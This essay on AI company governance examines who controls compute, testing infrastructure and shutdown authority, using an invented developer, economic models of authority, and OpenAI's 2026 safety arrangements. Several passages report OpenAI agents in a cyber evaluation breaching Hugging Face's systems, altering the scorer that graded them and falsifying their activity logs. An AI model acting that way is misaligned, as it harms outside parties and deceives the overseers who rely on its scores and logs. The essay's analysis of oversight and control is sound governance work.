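# Independent Safety Control of Compute, Testing and Shutdown in AI Companies

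## The shared resources and the ways of assigning them

AI developers are the companies that train the most capable general AI models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Each has a safety team, whose job is to assess and reduce its models' risks, and a larger set of operating units, which are the research, product and infrastructure groups that build models, sell them and run the machines. All of these groups use three resources. Compute is the processors and processor time that a developer uses to train, test and run models. Evaluation infrastructure is the test environments, graders (programs or other models that score a model's work), logs and model access that a developer needs to measure what a model can and will do. A shutdown mechanism is any technical means of stopping a training run, a released model or an agent (a model that uses tools to carry out a task over many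 steps), together with the permissions to use it.

People disagree about who should control these resources. A developer can leave them with its operating units and have safety staff advise, or it can give some or all of them to a specialist team with its own authority. Several intermediate arrangements exist, which differ mainly in which group needs the other's approval.

### From training to release

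Developers first pre-train a model on a very large body of text and other data, adjusting its weights, the numbers that determine its output, until it predicts that data well. In the next stage, reinforcement learning (RL), the model attempts tasks, graders score the attempts, and the training software shifts the weights toward whatever scored well. Both stages can occupy thousands of processors for weeks. According to Bu Shuqing's Chinese-language report for Wallstreetcn (2026), OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said that Astra, the company's flagship model of September 2026, was its first to train on more than 100,000 GPUs, the processors most developers use.

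Evaluation infrastructure and shutdown mechanisms already matter during RL, because a model may write code and use tools in environments much like those a tester would build, and it can do damage from there. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was running through a cybersecurity evaluation compromised systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company responded by stopping its frontier models from running in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that reached the internet, then reviewing the workloads one by one to decide which could safely resume.

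Testing proper means running a version of the model through evaluations and comparing the results with the limits in the developer's safety framework. The framework is the developer's published set of rules on which risks it tests for and what it must do when a model reaches a limit. The results can arrive quickly. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company had concluded the night before, based on a few days of internal tests on Astra and expert assessments, that it could not rule out "critical" hacking ability, the top level in its framework. Confirming this took more work. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra scored 100% on a benchmark of building attacks from known software flaws. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen those flaws in training, so it built a second set from 20 more recent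 ones. Experts also tested the model against a hardened browser and operating system. On September 1, the company announced that Astra had met the threshold.

A developer's own staff start using a model before its release, sometimes long before. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) defines this internal deployment as making a system available "exclusively for the developing organization", and notes that OpenAI had GPT-4 in house for six months before the public did. Here the term also covers staff use that continues after release. Outside researchers worry most about the use of these models for AI research itself. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) points out that developers increasingly apply their best models to building the next ones, with little external oversight. Published rules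 also cover internal use less thoroughly. The risk process in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* applies to released models, and to internal use only "in some cases", where the risk comes from a model getting around oversight.

A developer can release a model widely while restricting some of its abilities. OpenAI planned to do this with Astra, at first limiting its most advanced hacking abilities to a group of testers. Monitoring software would stop a task when it detected possible unauthorized activity. A developer can withdraw a model it runs on its own or rented machines by cutting off access, but it cannot recall copies of weights it has published.

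These stages overlap a good deal. In August 2026 OpenAI paused RL training for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. It held back a larger run for future versions of Astra until August 28, and during the same weeks it was preparing Astra for release. Someone had to decide which of those jobs could have machines and which had to stop.

### Why one pool serves everyone

The same processors can train a model, run it for customers or run a safety experiment. If a developer bought a separate fleet for each purpose, machines in one would sit idle while work queued for another. Stix and colleagues describe very large clusters on which employees both train and serve models. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* estimates how much compute five leading developers use, counting research, training and running models together. Software called a scheduler assigns jobs to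 machines, and the engineers who administer a shared scheduler can start or stop a training run, a customer service or a safety test with much the same permissions.

When safety teams share a cluster with other teams, a halt in the cluster also stops their experiments. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI tightened security and had to move work to new environments. It chose to move safety and alignment work first (alignment is the effort to make models behave as intended). That was a sensible priority, but safety researchers still depended on somebody else's migration schedule.

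Safety work also uses a lot of compute. OpenAI estimates that monitoring its models takes about 20% of the compute used to run the activity being monitored, though this varies widely between workloads. At that rate, a developer that runs agents on 10,000 processors needs roughly 2,000 more to monitor them. A request for that many processors competes with products and research more directly than a request for a few more staff.

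### One week under five arrangements

Larch, an invented developer, has 100,000 processors. In an ordinary week, the research group trains the next model on 50,000 of them, the product group serves customers on 40,000, and the remaining 10,000 form a pool for experiments and tests. The infrastructure group runs all of them. Two requests arrive for the same week. The product group is launching an image tool and expects to need 10,000 extra processors. The safety team needs 8,000 for seven days to test a recently finished model for hacking ability, because the research group plans to give that model to Larch's staff the following Monday. Together the requests exceed the pool by 8,000. Larch can free more processors only by slowing the training run or turning customers away.

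Suppose the operating unit holds the resource and safety staff advise. The heads of product and safety both go to the head of infrastructure, and if they cannot agree, the chief executive decides. The head of safety may argue that nobody should use the new model before the test is done, but no one has to act on that advice. The launch probably gets the processors, because customers will notice a shortage within hours, whereas very few people will notice a missing test. OpenAI's safety framework of April 2025, the *Preparedness Framework*, uses this arrangement for decisions about safeguards. An internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, the company's leadership can approve or reject them, and a board committee oversees the result.

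Something similar to Larch's week has happened at OpenAI. When an image generator went viral after its launch one March, the company moved "a bunch of compute" from research to serving users, Brockman recalled in a video that Gizmodo's *OpenAI Is Going Into the New Year With Some Real Loser Energy* quotes. He was speaking of research in general, so the episode shows that a launch can displace longer-term work, but not that safety tests lost compute.

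A guaranteed share reserves an amount of the resource for one team while another team runs it. Say Larch reserves 6,000 processors for safety, which the head of safety can use without asking anyone. Her test needs 56,000 processor-days (8,000 processors for seven days), so it takes a little over nine days on 6,000, and to finish by Monday she has to ask infrastructure for another 2,000. The product group gets the 4,000 left in the pool and must ask research to give up 6,000 from the training run, or ask safety for a loan. This arrangement improves the safety team's position but leaves two gaps. First, the infrastructure group still operates the processors and can fail to deliver them. This apparently happened to OpenAI's Superalignment team, which according to Fortune (2024) never received the 20% of compute that the company had publicly promised. Second, the safety team has no say over when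 the research group hands out the model, so research can do so on Monday with two days of testing left.

With a veto, the position is nearly the reverse. The safety team holds no machines, but it can block a specific decision, here the start of internal deployment. If the infrastructure team gives the whole pool to the launch, the head of safety can refuse to let staff have the model on Monday. The head of research, who wants it in use, then has to ask for permission and has a reason to free 8,000 processors from his own training run for the test. Whether this works depends on how long the refusal holds. If the chief executive can override the veto, she can still release the model to staff on Monday, though she has to do it as an explicit decision of her own. A veto is also useless against a decision the safety team never hears about, which is a bigger problem with internal deployment than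 with a public launch.

Custody means holding and running the resource, so that others must ask to use it. Larch could give the safety team custody of all 100,000 processors, but the team would then spend its days allocating capacity to customers and would in effect become an infrastructure group. Custody of the 10,000 in the pool is more plausible. In launch week, the head of product asks the head of safety for processors. She keeps 8,000, lends him 2,000 and sends him to research for the rest. Infrastructure cannot reassign the machines, so she needs no promise from it. However, she needs engineers who can keep the machines running at night, and she has to answer for processors that stand idle between tests. She also has to judge how much a product launch is worth, which is outside the job Larch hired her to do.

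Larch might instead split custody of the pool between infrastructure and safety, so that neither team can reassign it alone and the head of product has to persuade both. When the teams disagree, the outcome depends on who gets the machines by default, a detail that is easy to overlook in drafting. A deadlock protects the test if the pool belongs to testing until both teams release it, but it protects the launch if the pool goes to customers whenever demand rises.

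The same detail matters more for shutdown mechanisms. Split custody can mean that two teams must agree before anyone stops a runaway agent, which would be dangerous, or that either team can stop it and both must agree to resume, which is cautious. A company therefore needs to assign restart authority, the right to decide that stopped work may resume, separately from the authority to stop it. For a long-running model that it deployed internally, OpenAI built a monitor that can pause a session. The user may then examine the alert and continue if it was false, so restart authority rests with the person whose work the monitor interrupted. For the most serious alerts under its August 2026 rules, OpenAI pages its safety, security and research teams together and expects them to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI's announcement does not specify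 whether one of those teams can pause the work over the others' objection, or who decides when it resumes.

A developer can assign each resource differently. Larch could leave compute with the infrastructure team but guarantee the safety team a share, give the safety team custody of the evaluation infrastructure, and let any of several teams trigger a shutdown. But it cannot sensibly settle one resource and ignore the others, because a safety team with its own test environments can do little without processors to run them on.

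### Separation, integration and authority outside the company

People who favor separating safety work from operating units point to commercial pressure. The group that runs a resource is usually also responsible for a launch date or training schedule, and safety work is the easiest thing to postpone. Brockman himself described the March decision as "sacrificing the future for the present". In early 2026, OpenAI had to show investors revenues that would justify a $500 billion valuation, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI's ChatGPT push triggers senior staff exits* (2026). Such pressure affects everyone whose budget depends on products. Stix and colleagues add that developers have less reason to keep safeguards strong in internal deployment, because safeguards often make a model less capable and customers cannot see whether staff are using a weaker set. They propose an Internal Deployment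 Team for technical monitoring and review, and a separate board to oversee deployment decisions. However, a separated team may learn of problems late, because it gets its information from the people it checks.

That difficulty is the main argument for integration. Safety staff who sit with the researchers see a model's odd behavior during training, when changing a grader may still fix it, and their colleagues trust them when they object. OpenAI says its work on RL runs now includes improving the models that assign rewards and reducing behavior that exploits weak graders. Much of this work is on the training process itself, and an outside checker would struggle to do it. Brockman has argued that safety, alignment and capability must advance together as equal requirements, and OpenAI moved its safety team into its research organization in 2026, according to Parekh in *AI: OpenAI trims AI Applications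 down to 'AGI' basics*. The objection is that an integrated team's manager also wants the model finished. Being close to the work also doesn't guarantee that anyone understands what they see. OpenAI engineers noticed some unauthorized traffic from agents in May, before the Hugging Face attack, but grasped its wider significance only after an audit in July, according to Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) in *Who Can Say No?*. The episode is compatible with both views, since supporters of integration can reply that safety specialists working beside those engineers might have recognized the signs sooner.

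Another view is that some of the authority should lie outside the company, because every internal team, separate or integrated, ultimately works for the same chief executive. Rosenbacke and colleagues want a supervisor inside each developer who is paid from a pooled industry fund and does not report to the chief executive. The supervisor could halt actions on a short published list: starting a training run above a set amount of compute, releasing a model above a set level of capability, or letting agents operate outside their test environment. A contract would create this power, and a law would later secure it. Charnock and colleagues propose a milder measure, under which developers would disclose the capabilities, uses, safeguards and governance of the models they deploy internally, either publicly or in private reports to regulators. Rosenbacke and colleagues concede that a supervisor would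 still rely on the company for information and expertise, and that a developer that accepts this constraint alone may lose ground to its rivals. Outside authority to halt these actions would also leave much of the allocation problem unsolved. The proposed list does not cover internal deployment, so Larch's supervisor could not hold back Monday's handover unless the contract added that to the list. The safety team would also still need to get 8,000 processors from somebody inside the company.

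## What makes a safety team's authority real

Control of a shared resource consists of separate rights, which a company can give to different people. The power to halt a training run is only one of them. Eight of these rights matter for compute, evaluation infrastructure and shutdown mechanisms. For each one, the table covers the case in which Larch's head of safety holds only that right.

| Right | What she can do with it | How it fails on its own |
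|---|---|---|
| See | Read plans, logs and test results | She watches a problem grow and can only complain |
| Use | Run her own tests on Larch's processors and models | The infrastructure group takes the machines back |
| Allocate | Decide whose jobs run and whose wait | She cannot tell which job is the dangerous one |
| Block | Refuse a decision before anyone carries it out | The research group never brings her the decision |
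| Stop | Halt a run, an agent or a model already in use | Somebody resumes the work an hour later |
| Restart | Decide when stopped work may resume | Nobody stops the work in the first place |
| Appoint | Choose and dismiss the people who hold the other rights | Her appointees cannot get into the systems |
| Fund | Set the budget for staff and machines | Money does not buy access to an unreleased model |

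Suppose Larch's safety framework requires the head of safety to approve every internal deployment. But the research group sends her its plan on Friday for a handover on Monday, the infrastructure group decides whether she gets processors to test the model over the weekend, and the chief executive sets her budget and can replace her. She could still refuse, but she would be doing so without evidence, against colleagues who have some, and she would have to do it again with the next model.

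The rights to appoint and to fund are easy to overlook because people rarely exercise them. A chief executive who holds both hardly needs a formal override. Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest testing any supervisor by asking who can fire the supervisor and who pays the pension. They also distinguish technical control from institutional control. A working off switch gives a company only technical control, which is the ability to monitor and stop a system. Institutional control requires that particular people have the information, authority, independence and time to decide to do so.

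### Three kinds of independence

Software engineers have established terms for part of this problem. IEEE (2025), a professional body for engineers, publishes IEEE 1012, a standard for verification and validation. Verification checks whether the products of a development activity meet that activity's requirements, and validation checks whether the product does what its users need. The developer's own staff may share its blind spots and deadlines, so engineers also speak of *independent* verification and validation. *Definition of IV&V*, from Malaysia's digital government agency, Jabatan Digital Negara, reserves that term for work by an organization that is technically, managerially and financially independent of the developer. NASA has had such a program since 1993. Rosenbacke and colleagues describe it as a separate team, with its own managers and budget, that checks the software whose failure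 could kill astronauts.

Technical independence means that the checkers form their own view of the system instead of relying on the developer's. Without it, Larch's safety team might test in the research group's environments, with the research group's graders, and miss whatever those graders miss. AI adds a difficulty because the system under test may tamper with the tools used to test it. In the Hugging Face incident, according to Rosenbacke and colleagues, OpenAI's agents altered the scorer that graded them and falsified their own activity logs. A safety team that had only those scores and logs would have reached the wrong conclusion, even if it had been free to speak.

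Managerial independence means that the developer's managers do not direct the checkers. If Larch's head of research decides which tests count and when they must finish, even a skilled and well-funded team can spend its week on the wrong question. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite the Boeing 737 MAX, an airliner that crashed twice, killing 346 people, after its manufacturer had done much of the checking on the regulator's behalf.

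Financial independence protects a safety team's work from people who want less of it. Enron paid the accounting firm Arthur Andersen millions, Andersen signed Enron's books, and neither company survived. Such capture is probably less common than a budget cut at a bad moment. The US National Academies, which advise the government on science and engineering, recommend widening independent checks when an undiscovered error would have serious consequences, especially if the software has changed a lot and deadlines are tight. They note that deadlines and budget constraints tend to push managers to narrow those checks instead. An AI developer rushing to release a much-changed model is in the same position.

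A team can have all three kinds of independence and still have no power. It might test with its own tools, under its own director and with its own money, then send its findings to someone who ignores them. Independence also tends to reduce the information the team gets. A veto might keep the team from being ignored, but its value depends heavily on how much the team knows.

### A veto with little information

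*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. Its model shows when one person has formal authority but someone else has real authority.

A superior and a subordinate can carry out one project or none. The available projects all look alike at first, and some are so bad that neither person would choose at random. Each puts effort into learning what the projects are worth. The superior learns the value of every project with probability E, the subordinate does so with probability e, and otherwise each learns nothing. If the superior learns the values, she chooses the project she likes best. If only the subordinate learns them, he proposes the project he likes best, and she approves it because on average it is better for her than doing nothing. If neither learns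 them, they carry out no project.

Let B be the superior's gain from her favorite project and b the subordinate's gain from his. When his favorite goes ahead, she can expect a fraction α of B. When hers goes ahead, he can expect a fraction β of b. These fractions measure how far their interests agree. The costs of finding out are gₚ(E) for her and gₐ(e) for him. The payoffs are then:

Superior: EB + (1 − E)eαB − gₚ(E)

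Subordinate: Eβb + (1 − E)eb − gₐ(e)

In this example, the superior is Larch's head of safety, who can veto the plan for giving staff a new AI model. The subordinate is the head of research, who proposes the plan. Her veto is a little weaker than formal authority in the formal model, since she can refuse his plan but cannot impose her own. The example assumes that he revises it until she agrees. It sets B and b at 100, and α and β at 0.6, so there is a 60% chance that both prefer the same plan. A plan that only he prefers is worth nothing to her. She has few testers and little compute, so E is 0.1. He built the AI model, so e is 0.9.

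She discovers which plan is best 10% of the time. In another 81% of cases (0.9 × 0.9), only he knows, and she approves what he sends. In the remaining 9%, neither knows and the model stays where it is. Ignoring effort, her expected payoff is 58.6 (10 + 48.6). In roughly a third of all cases (0.81 × 0.4), she approves a plan she would have rejected if she had understood it.

Now suppose Larch abolishes her veto, so that he chooses and she only advises. At the same levels of effort, her payoff falls only to 55. The veto was worth just 3.6 points out of 100 because it changes the outcome only when both of them know what the plans are worth and they disagree. If Larch gave her enough testers and processors to raise E to 0.6, the veto would be worth 21.6 points.

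She might also have good reason to stop looking. By finding out, she gains the difference between the value of her favorite plan and what she can expect from his, which is 100 − 54 = 46 in the example. If she trusted him more and put α at 0.9, the gain would drop to 19, and she would put less effort into checking. Aghion and Tirole add that superiors approve things unread because of overload and urgency, since a superior with many subordinates has less attention for each, and one with a short deadline can make only a cursory investigation. They also mention, without working it out formally, that a subordinate may want to submit a project late if it would not please his superior. A safety team should probably treat a last-minute request as a possible sign that the team would object to the project.

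Two features of the model need care when applying it to safety. The first is that closer scrutiny discourages the subordinate, who works less hard on proposals that his superior may overrule. If his cost of effort is 50e², for instance, raising her scrutiny E from 0.1 to 0.6 cuts his effort e from 0.9 to 0.4, and her payoff rises to 69.6 instead of the 81.6 it would reach if he kept working as before. Aghion and Tirole distinguish this from cases such as embezzlement, where everyone knows beforehand what counts as a wrong action and more checking improves behavior. Much safety work is of this second kind. If Larch's framework forbids giving staff a model above a certain hacking ability without safeguards, closer checks on that rule should not discourage good research.

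The other feature, the superior's blind approval, matters more. She approves blindly because, in the model, a plan she would not have chosen is still no worse for her than doing nothing. With dangerous AI models, that assumption can fail. Suppose a bad plan gives her −200 instead of zero. Approving blindly is then worth 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 200, or −20, so she does better to refuse. Aghion and Tirole make a related point in a footnote. If some project would harm an uninformed superior, she can withhold approval until the subordinate discloses evidence that the proposed project is not the harmful one. This works only with what they call hard information, which the other party can verify. Test transcripts that the safety team can reproduce would qualify, unlike the head of research's assurance that the model seems fine.

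A veto can have force even when the head of safety is poorly informed, if the rules allow her to refuse for lack of evidence. It has very little force if she must first prove danger, or if her silence counts as consent.

The right to stop a project is usually weaker than the right to block it beforehand, because stopping it causes losses of its own. Aghion and Tirole model this with a subordinate who needs no prior approval and a superior who can reverse his project later at some loss to herself. She does so only when the loss she would avoid is greater. Suppose staff have come to rely on an AI model, and withdrawing it would mean a loss of 50 points for the head of safety in goodwill and disruption. She will then tolerate an expected harm of 30 that she would have blocked a week earlier.

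### Rewards for what a company can count

So far we have generously assumed that the people running the processors are neutral. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, studied employees who have several tasks, some much easier to measure than others. Paying for results on one task makes people put more effort into it and less into the others. If a factory pays by the piece, its workers may make more goods but of lower quality, or misuse shared equipment. Critics of paying teachers by test scores similarly argue that teachers will drill the tested skills and stop encouraging curiosity and teaching writing.

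Larch pays its head of infrastructure a bonus for keeping processors busy and customers' waiting times short, and both figures are on a screen all day. Nobody measures the value of a hacking test that finished on time, or the harm from one that did not. In the main version of Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, effort is equally burdensome to an employee whichever task he spends it on, so he moves it toward the task that pays. The head of infrastructure may therefore neglect safety work even if he isn't hostile to it. An hour spent arranging 8,000 processors for the safety team earns him nothing, and if those machines stand idle between tests, they lower the usage figure that his bonus depends on.

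Under this model, Larch has three possible remedies. It could weaken the bonus, because rewarding one task becomes less desirable when the other tasks competing for the same person's attention are harder to measure. In some cases a fixed salary is best. It could also restrict what he may do with the machines, for example by guaranteeing a share, since Holmstrom and Milgrom find that constraints can substitute for rewards when performance is hard to measure. Or Larch could redesign the jobs. In the model, the employer does best by putting the easily measured tasks in one job and the rest in another, with one person responsible for each task. This is a reason to give evaluation capacity to a separate holder on a flat salary, and not to split custody between two teams. The model also gives a reason not to pay safety staff by the number of tests they complete, since that would favor quick tests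 over hard ones.

These results depend on the model's assumptions. Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that dividing up the jobs does not affect what the employer knows, but supporters of integration believe it has a large effect.

### What integration gains and what it risks

The best argument for integration is that a veto can deprive the safety team of information it needs. In Aghion and Tirole's model, a subordinate expects βb if his superior learns enough to choose for herself, and eb if the choice falls to him. He therefore volunteers facts that make her investigation easier only if β is greater than e. At Larch β is 0.6 and e is 0.9, so the head of research does better to keep quiet about where the weak points are. If the safety team only advised, he would lose nothing by telling it everything, and he would gain a second opinion when he is stuck. Aghion and Tirole doubt that this last result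 holds once money can change the subordinate's behavior, but the basic worry is plausible because people are careful about what they tell someone who can stop their project.

Early access helps with much more than fixing a grader. Rosenbacke and colleagues observe that a release is the last of potentially hundreds of decisions, including which training environments to filter, which evaluations to run and which incidents to class as minor. Integrated staff can question these decisions as they arise, whereas the holder of a veto may not see their results until the model is finished, after weeks of computing. Aghion and Tirole give the similar example of outside members of a thesis jury, who usually have to accept the thesis if they get involved only when the documents arrive.

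A separate safety department also makes opponents of researchers and safety staff. Researchers may learn to present results in the best light and to appeal over the safety team's head, while safety staff may start to treat refusals as proof that they are doing their job. Rosenbacke and colleagues warn against counting stops for a similar reason, since many stops may reflect either vigilant supervision or poor control earlier on. They think the number of decisions that changed after a challenge is more informative. An integrated team might do well on that measure without stopping anything.

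The argument against integration is that integrated staff depend on the people they must sometimes refuse. If the head of research sets a safety researcher's pay and writes her review, she has reason to let a doubtful result pass, and may do so without noticing. Outsiders cannot easily tell whether such a team agrees with its colleagues because the work is sound or because disagreeing could hurt their careers. Integration also builds trust, and in the example trust cut the gain from checking from 46 to 19. That is harmless while everyone wants the same thing but dangerous when they do not, because by then the team has stopped looking. Rosenbacke and colleagues therefore want every consequential decision to be challenged by somebody whose pay and promotion do not depend on its going through.

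Much of this disagreement depends on how far the interests of researchers and safety staff coincide, which varies by decision. When a grader rewards a model for cheating, both groups want it fixed, and sitting together helps. But their interests diverge if a test may delay a launch by a month, and then the integrated team's freedom to refuse matters more than its access. A company can provide for both cases by seating safety staff among the researchers while having someone outside the research group appoint them, pay them and hear their objections. NASA has tried versions of this with engineers, and banks have with risk officers. Safety staff still get most of the early information this way, though probably not all of it, because their colleagues will know whom they answer to.

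### Testing two designs

Stix and colleagues at Apollo Research propose dividing the work of internal deployment between two bodies. The Internal Deployment Team tests a new model before staff can use it, with help from outside specialists, and applies the restrictions that the developer's safety framework requires. It reports the test results, the restrictions and the model's capabilities to the Internal Deployment Overseeing Board, which decides whether staff may use the model, who may use it and for what. The team opens access only after the board agrees, and both continue to review how people use the model.

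Giving the team control of access is a good answer to Larch's Monday problem, because the research group then cannot quietly hand out the model and explain later. It also means the people who run the tests do not have to make the unpopular decision themselves.

The proposal's weak point is how much the board knows. The board has formal authority, but if it relies on the team's report, the team has most of the real authority. Stix and colleagues would allow a developer to form the team from existing staff, and if those staff still answer to the head of research, he regains much of the control he appeared to have lost. The proposal offers some protection against this, because the board can demand further evaluations, bring in outside assessors, examine usage data and receive concerns through internal channels. The board would raise its own E by doing these things routinely, but not by meeting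 once a month to discuss a summary.

Under the proposal, neither body controls compute or has a protected budget, so the team might still have to ask the developer for its 8,000 processors. The design includes automatic lockouts when someone breaks the rules for using a model, but it does not say who may lift them. The developer would also appoint the board. Stix and colleagues prefer outside experts to employees, but concede that an external board can fail if others can disband or overrule it, citing what happened to OpenAI's previous board. For models that threaten national security, they suggest staffing the board from government agencies, so the company would no longer appoint it.

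Rosenbacke and colleagues start from the rights that the Apollo design does not protect. In their proposal, the supervisor would have the same access as an employee, but the chief executive would neither pay nor manage the supervisor. A concern would go first to a named senior person at the developer, then to its board and finally to an independent body, with a time limit at each step. The developer would publish a map showing who holds each power, who can override it and who must be told of the override. They expect imitations, in which a developer might write the list of triggers so that it never applies, or let exceptions to the supervisor's access grow until they cover the parts that matter.

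On paper, this supervisor is much harder to remove or deprive of resources than Larch's head of safety. But although the supervisor could impose a short emergency stop, only the independent body could extend it. That body would have five to seven members drawn from fields such as safety research, public health, law and investment. Under its proposed terms of reference, it would not evaluate models or inspect weights, because its main job is to judge developers' public answers about who holds control. It would therefore decide whether a stop continues while knowing less about the model than anyone else involved. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, its E is low, and the side with the better evidence is likely to prevail. The body would need its own technical staff, or a rule that a stop continues until the developer produces evidence the supervisor can verify.

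A strong power may also go unused. Rosenbacke and colleagues write that the Swiss financial regulator had worried about Credit Suisse for years and used many of its powers, but never the strongest, before the bank collapsed over a weekend in 2023. They present such cases as illustrations and do not claim that arrangements from other sectors will work for AI. Three of the researchers disclose that they also work on tools for the kind of decision review the paper recommends.

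A separate measure in their proposal may be the most useful to a team with little information. A developer would publish how long each generation of model took to build and how long an independent team took to complete a review that the team had specified in advance. The developer would also commit in advance to what the reviewers must finish before the next consequential step. If Larch's test took nine days because the team lacked processors, the delay would appear in the second figure. More importantly, an unfinished review would become a reason to wait, so the head of safety would not have to prove that the model is dangerous before she has tested it. Rosenbacke and colleagues think a developer can publish such a rule alone, but they would make it binding through a contract that takes effect once enough developers have signed.

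## Who holds these powers at AI companies today

The largest AI developers have mostly adopted weaker arrangements than either of these designs. Their safety staff assess a model and recommend safeguards, executives decide, and at some companies a board or a trust can intervene. Outsiders know most about OpenAI, which needed two state attorneys general not to object to its 2025 restructuring, and Anthropic, which had to file a prospectus before it sold shares to the public in November 2026.

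### OpenAI's advisers, chief executive and board committee

Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025, an internal Safety Advisory Group assesses which threats to plan for, whether a model has crossed a capability limit and whether the safeguards are good enough. Its conclusions are only recommendations. The chief executive, Sam Altman, or a designated alternate decides whether the model is safe enough to release (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*). The group may still have considerable authority in practice, since Altman presumably learns most of what he knows about a model's dangers from its assessments.

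The group's position looks less secure than it did in 2025. In May 2026 OpenAI published a second document, the Frontier Governance Framework, to comply with Californian and European rules. Not For Private Gain (2026), an advocacy coalition critical of the restructuring, compared the two documents and found that the newer one omits the group's responsibility for those judgments and a promise to stop further development once a model reaches the critical level. The older document also provides for outside testing, while the newer one says only that OpenAI "may solicit" outside input. California can penalize OpenAI for breaking the newer, weaker rules, but apparently not, under the same law, for breaking the older ones.

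By September 2026 the Preparedness Framework was also out of date. OpenAI had planned to add safeguards for critical models before any model reached that level, but Astra reached it first. In August the company had said it would update the framework and adopt new safeguards. Until it did, Altman and his advisers were choosing protections for their most dangerous model without a written standard that anyone could hold them to.

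OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can overrule the chief executive. *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) announced that the committee would become an independent committee of the board, chaired by Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University. Company leaders would brief the committee on the tests of each major model. Together with the full board, the committee could delay a release until OpenAI had dealt with the committee's concerns.

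In October 2025 OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a company that has a stated public purpose as well as shareholders. A nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, controls it. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, agreed not to object to the change, subject to conditions in the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025). The memorandum places OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee in the nonprofit, not in the company it oversees. A contract between the nonprofit and the company gives the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. The committee can require safeguards or halt a release, even if OpenAI's own risk limits would allow the release.

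That last power is important because it lets the committee refuse when the tests were too few or too hurried, even with little information. If the committee could act only after a model crossed a limit, it would have to argue about test results with the people who ran the tests.

The memorandum also covers several of the other rights in Larch's table. The nonprofit alone appoints the company's directors, and it can remove them. On safety and security, those directors must consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' financial interests. Kolter may attend every meeting of the company's board and its committees, and he receives the same information as its directors. The company must provide the staff, models and technology that the nonprofit reasonably needs, free of charge. If they disagree about what is reasonable, the nonprofit's board decides. Larch's head of safety has no comparable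 right when she asks for 8,000 processors.

There is some evidence that the committee uses its power. Testifying in the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman, Kolter said that the committee had formally requested a delay twice, and that many other times it had held up a model by asking for information or more data before its final review. He also said that the company had not pushed back. His testimony is encouraging and suggests that asking questions has delayed more releases than formal requests for delay have. But according to Not For Private Gain, the public doesn't know when or why the committee used its formal powers.

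Outsiders also cannot tell whether the committee has to approve a training run, a hazardous test or the start of internal deployment. The memorandum mentions halting the release of models and systems. The broader approval right covers safety and security in "model development and deployment", but OpenAI has not published the contract or explained how it interprets those words.

The Hugging Face attack began in a hazardous OpenAI test. Not For Private Gain recounts that on June 27 staff traced suspicious behavior by agents to the evaluation but saw no need to stop the tests. On July 4 the agents crashed an internal server. OpenAI patched it and resumed its cyber evaluations three days later. These were safety decisions in any ordinary sense, and nobody outside the company knows whether the committee heard about them before the attack. OpenAI says the committee is overseeing the investigation.

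The committee's members are part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the nonprofit employs anyone to help them oversee the company. They may therefore depend heavily on briefings from the people they oversee. A few full-time staff with access to test transcripts might help the committee more than any further legal power.

Its independence also has limits. In September 2026, Not For Private Gain counted Kolter as the only nonprofit director who did not also sit on the company's board. Two newer directors, David Vélez and Robin Vince, had joined both boards, and each runs a business that OpenAI profiles on its website as a customer. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) had required at least two nonprofit directors, including the committee's chair, to be off the company's board within a year.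 OpenAI appears to have met this condition weeks before the deadline. Stokel-Walker reports that Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, joined the foundation's board in September and attends the company's board as a non-voting observer. Even so, most of the people who would settle a dispute over the nonprofit's resources are also directors of the company that would have to supply them.

### The 2026 reorganization of OpenAI's safety teams

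Below board level, OpenAI moved toward integrating safety with research. In July 2026 Mark Chen, its chief research officer, told staff that the safety teams would report to Mia Glaese, whose new title was vice president of research and safety. Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, was leaving, and Saachi Jain became his interim replacement. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*, counts this as the second time in less than two years that OpenAI had placed its safety organization under a research lead.

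Chen made the usual case for integration. He wanted safety work to have "an earlier and more direct role in shaping key model, product and launch decisions", according to Engadget's *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization*. The drawback is that Glaese is responsible for both research and safety. When the two conflict, she can settle the matter herself, and an objection might never reach the Safety Advisory Group or the board committee in its original form.

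The agents had been misbehaving since May, and news of the reorganization came out only just before the Hugging Face attack, so it would be wrong to blame the reorganization for the attack. The earlier failures happened while safety systems still had its own long-serving head. Those failures are only a weak argument for integrating safety with research, because OpenAI had moved safety closer to research once before.

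A dispute followed in August over OpenAI's Preparedness team, which assessed whether the company's models could cause catastrophes and designed ways to contain the risks. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July and assigned its areas, such as biological and cyber risks, to senior staff in existing teams. According to Constantin's *OpenAI preparedness team* (2026), the company called this streamlining before a public listing.

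OpenAI denied the report. "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," a spokesperson said, adding that it had research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement, all reporting to Jain. The company gave ETV Bharat the same statement for *OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team* (2026). Constantin, whose article had repeated the original report, added the denial and conceded that she should have asked for comment first. The Financial Times had not withdrawn its story when she updated her article.

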